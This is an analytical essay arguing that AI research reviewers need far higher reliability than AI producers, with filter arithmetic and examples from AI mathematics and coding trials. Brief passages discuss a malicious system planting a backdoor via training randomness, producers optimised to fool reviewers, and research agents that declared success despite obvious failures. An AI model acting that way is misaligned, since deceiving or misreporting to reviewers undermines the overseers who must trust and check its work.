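# Why useful AI research reviewers may need far higher reliability than useful AI research producers

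## The argument and the quantities it rests on

Some AI systems now produce research in science and mathematics by writing proofs, running experiments, analysing data and drafting whole papers. Others review research by reporting what is wrong with it or whether it can be accepted. Both kinds make mistakes, and the same error rate can matter far more in one job than in the other.

Suppose a system proves one conjecture in twenty. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs mechanically can give it a hundred conjectures, discard about ninety-five failed attempts and keep about five theorems. Suppose another system reviews papers for a journal and misses the fatal error in one of every twenty flawed papers. If the editor publishes whatever it approves, those papers will appear in the journal with nothing to distinguish them from the sound ones. The prover is useful even though it fails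 at 95% of what it tries, but an editor might reasonably refuse to rely on the reviewer even though it fails on only 5% of the flawed papers.

The contrast suggests an argument about which kind of system becomes useful first:

1. Judging research may be intrinsically easier than doing it.
2. People can discard a producer's failures, so a low success rate is enough to make it worth running.
3. People accept a reviewer's misses as sound work, so it needs a very high catch rate before anyone can rely on its approval.
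4. Reviewing may therefore become useful later than producing, although it is the easier task.

Steps 1 to 3 make step 4 possible but don't guarantee it. A system with general capability *c* has a success rate *p(c)* as a producer and a catch rate *d(c)* as a reviewer. Producing becomes useful at the lowest capability where *p(c)* reaches some threshold *p\**, and reviewing at the lowest capability where *d(c)* reaches *d\**. Reviewing needs less capability because it is the easier task, but more because its threshold is higher. It becomes useful later than producing only if the second effect is larger. For example, an imaginary model that produces sound work 20% of the time and catches 80% of serious flaws would be useful as a producer but not yet as a reviewer if the thresholds were 5% and 99%. If the reviewing threshold were 70% instead, the model would be useful as both.

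No single publication seems to set out all four steps, though each step has its defenders. Jan Leike made the best-known case for step 1 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. For step 2, Cook argues in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable if checking it is far easier than finding it. Mathematics already has something like the prover above. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that an OpenAI model had just helped to solve one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, although a database of AI attempts at these problems showed success rates of one to two percent. The mathematician Terence Tao called that solution perhaps the least ambiguous of its kind. He told Quanta Magazine,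 for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that the work involves "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks."

The closest statement to step 3 is a comment in the online discussion of an earlier Leike post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The commenter, evidently Leike himself since he refers to an essay on Leike's blog as his own, wrote that an evaluator's precision matters much more than its recall, because accepting bad proposals causes the harm, while more computation can replace good proposals that the evaluator rejects. He had human evaluators in mind, but the reasoning also applies to AI evaluators. For step 4, the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a similar lag across the whole research process, though it observes this in current systems rather than deducing it from thresholds. It reports that AI systems have become better at producing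 things that look like research than at verifying them, and that automated reviews can read coherently while missing decisive flaws in method.

This asymmetry in reliability is easy to confuse with one in speed. Martin Monperrus argues that AI generates papers and code at machine speed while people check them at human speed, and concludes that machines must do the checking. But a reviewer fast enough to keep up with any producer can still miss too many errors.

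### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A *serious flaw* is an error that invalidates a main claim of the work. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts or rejects each of 100 papers, 40 of which contain a serious flaw.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 2 (false passes) | 38 (catches) | 40 |
| Sound | 54 | 6 (false alarms) | 60 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

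The *flaw base rate*, *b*, is the share of papers with a serious flaw before review, here 40%. The *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of seriously flawed papers that the reviewer rejects, here 38 of 40, or 95%. A *false pass* is a seriously flawed paper that the reviewer accepts, and the false-pass rate, *f*, is 1 − *d*, or 5%. A *false alarm* is a sound paper that the reviewer rejects, or a sound passage that it flags as wrong. Here the reviewer rejects 6 of 60 sound papers, or 10%.

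A reader of the accepted papers cares instead about the share of them that is flawed. This share is 2 out of 56, or about 3.6%, and it changes with the base rate even if the reviewer gets no better or worse.

A catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate beside it, since a reviewer that rejects everything catches every flaw.

A producer's *success rate*, *p*, is the share of its attempts that are correct and worth having. The flaw base rate of its raw output is 1 − *p*, so the 100 papers in the table could come from a producer that succeeds 60% of the time. For the conjecture-prover, 95% of the raw output would be wrong. A *filter* is anything that separates the good attempts from the bad, such as a proof checker, a test, a human expert or an AI reviewer. A *sole reviewer* is one whose approval people act on with no further check.

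Some studies plant several errors in a manuscript and count how many a reviewer finds. This gives a *per-error catch rate*, which can differ greatly from the catch rate for whole papers. For example, a reviewer who finds each error 30% of the time, independently, will find at least one of three fatal errors about 66% of the time. A reviewer may also find an error without rejecting the paper, so neither rate converts directly into the other.

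*Time horizon* also puts producers and reviewers on the same scale. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The rate matters because a system that completes half of four-hour tasks may reach 80% only on much shorter ones.

The phrase "false positive" has opposite meanings in two bodies of work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) study verifiers, models that judge whether each of many candidate solutions is correct. There, a positive is a verdict of "correct", so a false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, or a false pass. In work on error detection, a positive is a flagged error, so a false positive is a false alarm.

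The number of false positives can depend heavily on whether rejection or acceptance counts as the positive. *Stop asking large language models to verify large language…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a small test of a citation filter on about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones. The filter rejected 19, all of them fabricated, and accepted the rest. With rejection as the positive, it made no false positives and its precision was 1.00, but with acceptance as the positive, it made 33 false positives. Under either definition, it caught 19 of the 52 fabricated citations, about 37%.

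### Whether judging is easier than doing

Leike supports step 1 with many examples. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would imply that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Employers judge an employee's work, though imperfectly, in far less time than the work took.

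For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours. Four reviews take perhaps 12 hours in total, yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he extends the claim to academic research generally, including alignment research.

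The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it looks. At a conference that accepts one paper in four, two committees choosing papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions. Two careful committees can also agree to accept the same flawed paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials of human peer review, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted, and training helped little. So a low-effort review gives some information about a paper's quality, which is enough for step 1 of Leike's argument, but his figures don't show what share of flaws reviewers catch.

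He also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. Deliberate deception worries him more. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and an evaluator who did not know the trick would miss it. If reviewers are not allowed to run a suspicious piece of code, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds a more everyday case. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years.

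Critics have several objections to the principle that verification is easier than generation. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* attributes the intuition to a biased sample. People who have thought a lot about P and NP draw their examples from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so checking looks easy to them.

The most important objection for reviewing comes from a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, who argues that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. The commenter cites the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence, and adds that formalising an argument helps little because someone must still argue informally that the formal concepts match what people care about. For example, designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken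 a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand, and still nobody can prove that AES is secure.

Another participant illustrated the worry with a hypothetical in which 2^200 possible texts look to a human reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and 2^100 of them are correct. A promising text picked at random is then correct with probability 2^−100, and choosing the ones that look even better does not raise that probability enough. The reply in the thread was that the same count would imply that nearly all persuasive proposals by human authors are worthless, which is false because authors do not pick at random from everything that might persuade.

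Defenders of step 1 also pointed out that "recognition is not trivial" and "recognition is as hard as generation" are different claims, which seems right. Gullible reviewers produce many false passes, which is a reason to worry about step 3. But their gullibility doesn't show that producing a good argument is easier than judging one, since people could be bad at judging even if it is the easier job.

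The thread's objection about optimisation is harder to set aside, because training a system to write proposals that reviewers like also rewards it for proposals that fool them. A reviewer's catch rate then depends partly on the producer, and a rate measured on honest mistakes may be too optimistic for work optimised to win approval.

### What it means for a reviewer to arrive

Claims that AI reviewing "has arrived", or will soon, can mean three things with very different demands.

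The weakest is that an AI reviewer matches a human reviewer on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases. How reliable that makes it depends on how well the human finds errors. A system that only equalled the reviewers in the trials above would miss most of the errors it was shown.

An AI reviewer can also be worth using if it lists possible errors and a person decides which are real. A missed error leaves that person no worse off, as long as she reads as carefully as she would have alone, and a false alarm takes some of her time. A modest catch rate can therefore be enough. Stanford HAI's *AI’s growing role as scientific peer reviewer* describes an experiment of this kind, in which James Zou and collaborators gave AI assistance to human reviewers on roughly 20,000 reviews. Zou considers AI strongest at finding objective inconsistencies that someone can check, and weaker at judging novelty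 or significance.

A reviewer must meet a much higher standard before people can rely on it alone. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated research. He distinguishes this from AI that does research as well as the top human experts, because people might still need to supervise and evaluate such a system's work.

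The four-step argument compares a producer whose results pass through a filter with a reviewer whose reports nothing checks. The contrast fades in other arrangements. A producer whose results people used unchecked would need a very high success rate, and a reviewer whose reports a human expert goes through can be useful despite a good many misses. The last system before someone acts is the one that needs high reliability, and a sole reviewer is that system by definition.

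Step 2 also assumes that there is a way to filter the producer's output. If a proof checker does the filtering, a producer can become useful however unreliable AI reviewers are. If human experts do it, their time limits how much output can be checked. But if an AI reviewer is the only practical filter, a producer that usually fails cannot become useful until that reviewer is good enough, so step 4 fails in that field.

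## How a research producer that usually fails can still be useful

Suppose for now that the filter is perfect, accepting every good attempt and rejecting every bad one. A failed attempt then wastes only the time and money spent producing and checking it. Let *c* be the cost of generating one attempt, *r* the cost of checking it, and *v* the value of a success.

Each attempt costs *c* + *r* and yields *v* with probability *p*, the producer's success rate, so its average gain is *pv* − (*c* + *r*). The producer pays for itself when this is positive, which means when

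*p* > (*c* + *r*)/*v*

The right-hand side is the producing threshold *p\** from the four-step argument, which depends on how much a result is worth relative to the cost of making and checking one attempt. If a result is worth a thousand times that cost, a producer that succeeds slightly more than once in a thousand tries is worth running. If it is worth only twice that cost, the producer must succeed more than half the time.

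A producer needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success, so each success requires (*c* + *r*)/*p*, including *r*/*p* for checking. For example, suppose each lemma would take a mathematician 200 hours to prove. An AI attempt uses computing worth an hour of her time, and she needs four hours to check it. The break-even success rate is (1 + 4)/200, or 2.5%.

| Success rate | Generation per success | Checking per success | Net gain from 100 attempts at different lemmas | Independent attempts at one lemma for a 95% chance of a proof |
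|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 hours | 400 hours | −300 hours | 299 |
| 10% | 10 hours | 40 hours | +1,500 hours | 29 |
| 50% | 2 hours | 8 hours | +9,500 hours | 5 |

At a success rate of 1%, she spends 400 hours checking for each correct proof, when she could have written it herself in 200. Even with free computing, the producer would need a 2% success rate to break even, because she would still have to check every attempt. If a free program checked the proofs for her, the break-even rate would fall to 0.5%, and the computing for each correct proof would cost as much as 100 hours of her time. So a producer that is useless to a mathematician who reads every attempt can still be useful to one who has a proof checker.

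The formula also treats checking as a fixed cost, though it may take minutes to reject a hopeless attempt and days to confirm a good one. Keep *r* for the cost of rejecting a failure and write *s* for the cost of confirming a success. The condition becomes

*p* > (*c* + *r*)/(*v* − *s* + *r*)

If the mathematician can reject a failed proof in 15 minutes but needs 40 hours to confirm a sound one, the break-even success rate falls from 2.5% to about 0.8%, even though confirming a proof now takes ten times as long. A producer with a very low success rate can therefore be worth running if its failures are easy to spot, but wrong proofs that look plausible take much longer to reject.

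### Repeated attempts at one problem

If each attempt at a problem independently has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A producer with a 1% success rate would then have a 63% chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source software projects. They used the projects' tests to recognise working fixes. The model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Repeated attempts let the model overtake a much stronger system because the tests could pick out the fixes that worked.

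If every attempt at every issue had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts per issue would have fixed practically all of them, but 44% remained unfixed. Some issues were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible, so a failure was evidence that the next attempt at the same issue would fail too. Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore overstates how much repetition helps.

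The same pattern appears in research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 conjectures from Bloom's website of Erdős's problems. Bloom chose open conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

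The computer did the checking, so *r* was close to zero and each resolution cost roughly *c*/*p*. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, that is about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be considered modest for an important open problem. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so nearly all of the $10,000 went to failed attempts.

Astra could spend well over the $300 budget on each conjecture. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the test used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. The researchers recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded a third resolution, which had cost $405.

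Two successes against none is also a small difference, and one attempt per conjecture leaves room for luck. The authors later ran more attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets. It resolved one of its two original conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, so luck does not explain those two. It resolved three more conjectures in only some attempts, one in two of four and the other two in one of three each. It did not resolve any of another 56 conjectures in a total of 172 attempts.

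Across these 61 conjectures, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. With an independent 7% chance on every attempt, it would have resolved about a dozen conjectures, but it resolved five. Repeated attempts helped on the three that it solved only some of the time, but added nothing on the two that it always solved and little or nothing on the many that it never solved.

The five resolutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or over $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the original test. The average success rate of a first attempt is therefore a poor guide to how likely the hundredth is to succeed. It may be better to spend money on new problems than on more attempts at old ones.

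### When people have to check the results

In the lemma example, a correct proof counted as a success, but a research result must also be worth having, and judging that can take longer than checking that it is correct. Google DeepMind published unusually complete figures from an experiment with Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running the agent for a week in December 2025 on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. They did not have enough experts to read 700 answers, so they used Aletheia's built-in verifier, which judges proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, to narrow them down.

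The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly reduced these to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined those closely and consulted outside experts when unsure whether a correct solution was new.

| Stage | Number | Share of 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers passed by Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
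| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 212 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 12 were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question itself was open-ended. The perfect filter assumed here would have removed the 137 flawed answers before people saw them. It would also have kept any good answers among the 488 that the verifier rejected. The team did not grade those 488, so the lower rows of the table are minimum figures.

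Aletheia's success rate was 9% if any correct proof counts and 0.7% if the result must also be new. The gap comes mostly from 50 proofs that were valid but mathematically meaningless because they addressed an interpretation of the problem that Erdős did not intend. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem, making it too easy. More often, Aletheia lacked information about which of several valid definitions the website used.

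Another eight of the 13 meaningful answers repeated existing solutions. Aletheia had found five of these in the literature and had apparently rediscovered the other three. The team's longest and hardest job was finding out whether each solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question. A program that checks proofs cannot do either. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), likewise says that a proof assistant establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone must still ask whether the statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new.

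This is also why sources disagree about how many new solutions Aletheia found. Feng and colleagues first counted nine, then reduced the number to five after searching the literature and consulting outside experts. Two of the five solve a whole problem, and three solve one part of a problem. They warned that five was at best an upper bound. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives four. Such a count can keep falling for years, because someone may still find an older proof.

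It is doubtful whether Aletheia passed its break-even point. The team's experts judged that none of the five solutions would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of graduate-student exercises. So *v* was small, while *r* included the time of mathematicians on several continents. Feng and colleagues object that claims about AI accelerating science usually leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers, correcting subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. They still expect the balance to improve. Mathematicians working with AI did generalise one of the five solutions into a research paper.

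The second round of First Proof, a test built on unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, shows how much expert checking AI submissions can require. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, four AI systems produced 39 submissions on ten problems, and 30 expert referees reviewed them, with two or three assigned to each submission. At least one submission passed on seven of the ten problems. That success rate is far above Aletheia's, but the referees still had to write 78 to 117 reports, or 11 to 17 for each problem solved.

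### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

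The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, is not the model's success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may also have solved problems that the company left out. Some of the manuscripts offer only partial solutions. Most importantly, about half of the results had not been fully verified when OpenAI released them.

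Counting only the results with Lean proofs gives a rough lower figure. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), an article from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. If each family has one main result, that makes about 156 computer-checked results, or 4% of the problems attempted. This figure covers only correctness. The Aletheia experiment showed how far the number can fall once experts check whether a correct result answers the intended question and is new.

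The number of attempts needed to produce the results is also uncertain. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can run the model. If OpenAI had made many attempts at each problem and kept the best, the success rate per attempt would be lower and the generation cost per success higher. OpenAI did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem.

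The corrections began within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

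Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but that is weak evidence of how many are wrong, because few people can have read many of them in a day. Sutherland expects most to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Liu also reports that an AI reviewer found mistakes in 11 of the preprints.

OpenAI's release is probably the best evidence that a producer can fail most of the time and still be worth running. Liu expects that, if the claimed results hold up, leading journals would accept many of them and they would mark major advances in their fields. A few such results could justify thousands of failed attempts that each took three hours of computing. The larger uncertainty is how much work it would take to find out which results hold up.

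### Research without a proof checker

The evidence is thinner and less encouraging for research that ends in a paper rather than a proof. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies.

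In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra put four ideas for machine-learning papers through a chain of six AI agents. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required the first author to be an AI system.

Both trials are too small to establish a success rate. A producer that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. A success rate of one in four, if it held up, would be enough to make the producer worth using whenever a good paper is worth more than four times the cost of producing and checking an attempt.

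Three of Trehan and Chopra's four attempts failed before there was a finished paper, so those failures took relatively little time to review. But Trehan and Chopra also found that their agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, so someone other than the agent had to notice them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced finished studies, and the people who judged them had already worked on the same questions. Few open questions have a reviewer that well prepared, so for most new research, *r* would include the time a reviewer needs to learn the problem.

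### Who pays for the filtering

The break-even formula adds *c* and *r* as if one person paid both. Often the person who runs the producer pays only *c* and sends the output to someone else, who pays *r*. The sender then gains whenever *p* exceeds *c*/*v*. In the lemma example, that threshold is 0.5%, while the break-even rate counting both costs is 2.5%. If a producer's success rate falls between the two, the sender profits from sending out its attempts, but checking them costs other people more than the sender gains.

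The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ran into this problem while paying rewards for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a stream of AI-generated reports about flaws that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four members of a small security team for at least half an hour and sometimes several hours. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

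If three people spent half an hour each on every report, the team would need about 10 hours of checking per real flaw at the old rate and 30 at the new one. A language model can write a false report in minutes, so the senders lost almost nothing when they were wrong. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, which lowered *v* for the senders but didn't change the value of a real report to curl's users.

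The work of checking can also fall on colleagues. He et al. (2026) describe software developers who write code faster than their colleagues can review it. Once reviewers have no time left, faster generation no longer increases the number of good results. If each attempt takes four hours to check, a team with 1,000 hours a year for checking can check 250. With a success rate of 1%, it will find two or three good ones, whether the producer makes 250 attempts or 250,000. The team can find more only if the success rate rises or checking takes less time.

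Mathematicians made a similar complaint about OpenAI's release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal proof. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, was overwhelmed just by reading the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

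As that last reaction suggests, experts may stop reading if most of what they receive is bad, and they would then miss the good results too. The assumption of a perfect filter leaves out this problem. Experts considered OpenAI's manuscripts because of the company's name, and would not have given an unknown sender the same attention.

OpenAI did take on some of the filtering. It produced Lean proofs for many of the results and promised to fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks it should have gone further and announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. In at least one case, formal checking took the company less time than finding the proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures for its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes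 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The solution took 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalise and verify. But mathematicians then disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one, so they still needed to do their own checking.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions without the failures "a numerator without a denominator." Someone deciding whether to spend a week on one of these manuscripts needs an estimate of *p*. The failures would help provide one, especially if OpenAI sorted them by type of problem.

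## How good the filter must be when most output is wrong

The reviewer in the earlier table of 100 papers caught 95% of the flawed papers and accepted 90% of the sound ones. Because 60 of the papers were sound, about 96% of those it accepted were sound. If the same reviewer judged the output of a producer that succeeds 1% of the time, only about 15% of what it accepted would be sound.

The reviewer is no worse in the second case, but far more bad work reaches it. Let *t* be the share of correct works that a filter passes, which is 1 minus its false-alarm rate, and let *f* be its false-pass rate, as before. Of all the producer's attempts, a share *pt* is correct and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is flawed and passes. The share of passed works that are correct is therefore

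*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose the 1% producer makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 are correct, and the filter passes 90 of those. If it also passes 10% of the 9,900 wrong attempts, 990 wrong works get through, and only 8% of what passes is correct. If it catches 99% of the wrong attempts, 48% of what passes is correct, which still gives the user only about even odds. Raising that share to 90% requires a filter that passes only 0.1% of the wrong attempts.

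The formula can also be turned round. If a user wants a share *q* of the passed works to be correct, the false-pass rate can be at most

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*

For a target of 95% and a filter that passes 90% of correct works, this gives:

| Producer's success rate | Highest acceptable false-pass rate | Catch rate needed | Flawed works the filter may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 95.3% | 1 in 21 |
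| 10% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1 in 190 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 99.95% | 1 in 2,090 |

When a producer's success rate is already low, each further tenfold drop cuts the reviewer's acceptable false-pass rate about tenfold. The break-even calculation made a 1% success rate look sufficient because it assumed a perfect filter, so a producer can succeed that rarely only if its reviewer lets very few bad results through. A proof checker can make a very low success rate workable, at least for correctness, but an AI reviewer can do so only if it is much more reliable than it would need to be for mostly sound papers.

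Existing AI reviewers of proofs fall well short of this. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a validator that rejected 5% of valid proofs and passed between 10% and 38% of invalid ones, depending on the test set. For 95% of the proofs that validator passed to be correct, the producer would have to be right 68% to 88% of the time.

In Aletheia's week on the Erdős problems, its verifier passed 63 correct answers and 137 flawed ones, leaving aside those too ambiguous to grade, so 31.5% of the answers it passed were correct. If all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, it passed about 22% of the wrong answers, and if some of the 488 were right, it passed a larger share. For 95% of the passed answers to be correct, it could have passed only three wrong ones alongside the 63 correct ones.

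A filter this weak can still save work if someone checks what it passes. If the filter's false-pass rate is 1%, a mathematician would have to read 189 of the 1% producer's 10,000 attempts, and 90 of those would be correct. Her own false-pass rate could be as high as 4%, because nearly half of what she read would be correct. This assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot than the ones the filter removed, which is optimistic because the filter has removed the obvious ones.

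Rejecting correct work matters less when it is easy to make more attempts. The share of passed works that are correct depends on *t* and *f* only through their ratio, so a filter that passes 9% of correct works and 0.01% of flawed ones gives the same share as one that passes 90% and 0.1%. The stricter filter needs ten times as many attempts to pass the same number of correct works. With a single attempt, a strict filter can do more harm than good. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed an AI agent that fixed 32.5% of the issues in a software benchmark on the first try. Discarding the fixes that an AI verifier rated below 50% lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second try.

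### The ceiling on repeated attempts

A user whose first attempt fails the filter can keep trying until something passes. Iyengar gives the chance that this produces a correct answer within *n* attempts, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It is the chance that anything passes, multiplied by the share of passed works that are correct. If *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that a single attempt passes, this comes to

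(*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*)

More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged. For the 1% producer and a filter that passes 90% of correct works, the chance of ending with a correct answer is:

| False-pass rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.6% | 57% | 90% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 41% | 48% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

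The first three filters are nearly indistinguishable after 10 attempts but very different after 1,000. Iyengar proves that false passes reduce the chance of success by at most *nf*, so a short trial can make a mediocre filter look perfect. A bad filter also makes the producer look faster. With a false-pass rate of 10%, the first pass comes after about 9 attempts on average, compared with about 111 if there are no false passes.

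*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling for models that write programs. The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output. They used these tests as the filter and treated a program as correct if it also passed the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of the two sets with many more tests.

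One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests because the inputs were all integers, but failed the extended set, which included decimals.

Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval+ task and 50 at each MBPP+ task. The researchers excluded tasks where the original tests rejected programs that passed the extended ones, so the original tests, which served as the filter, sometimes passed incorrect programs but never rejected correct ones. The share of a model's passing programs that were correct gave the accuracy it could reach with unlimited attempts.

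Weaker models had lower ceilings, and many could not match the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, with any number of attempts. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the tests were wrong.

This casts some doubt on the earlier result in which DeepSeek's model overtook a stronger system by making 250 attempts at each software issue. That experiment used the same tests to select fixes and to score them, so an incorrect fix that passed the tests counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues say they would have missed the gap between models entirely if they had scored programs with the original tests.

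### Stronger producers make errors that are harder to catch

The finding about weaker models concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. The false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass, tends to be higher for stronger models. Using data from the same study, Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by accuracy almost matched the ranking by false-pass rate.

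Both findings can be true because a weak model writes many more wrong programs, even though a strong model's wrong programs are about twenty times as likely to pass. Suppose the weak model succeeded 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. With those false-pass rates and no false alarms, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

So *f* depends on the producer as well as the filter, and the figures in the inversion table can shift when the producer changes. A better producer can tolerate a higher false-pass rate, but its errors may also raise that rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that one verifier's catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger, so its false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83%. If the verifier kept passing the same share of correct answers, a producer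 with a 50% success rate would have to reach 72% to keep the passed work as reliable as before.

Recalibration can help when the filter gives scores. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker model using 19 reward models, which score answers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When Iyengar reset the marks so that each model's correct answers passed 90% of the time, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would give. A reviewer that only accepts or rejects has no pass mark to reset. With either kind of reviewer, a catch rate measured on last year's producer may not apply to this year's.

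### Answers that pass only after many attempts

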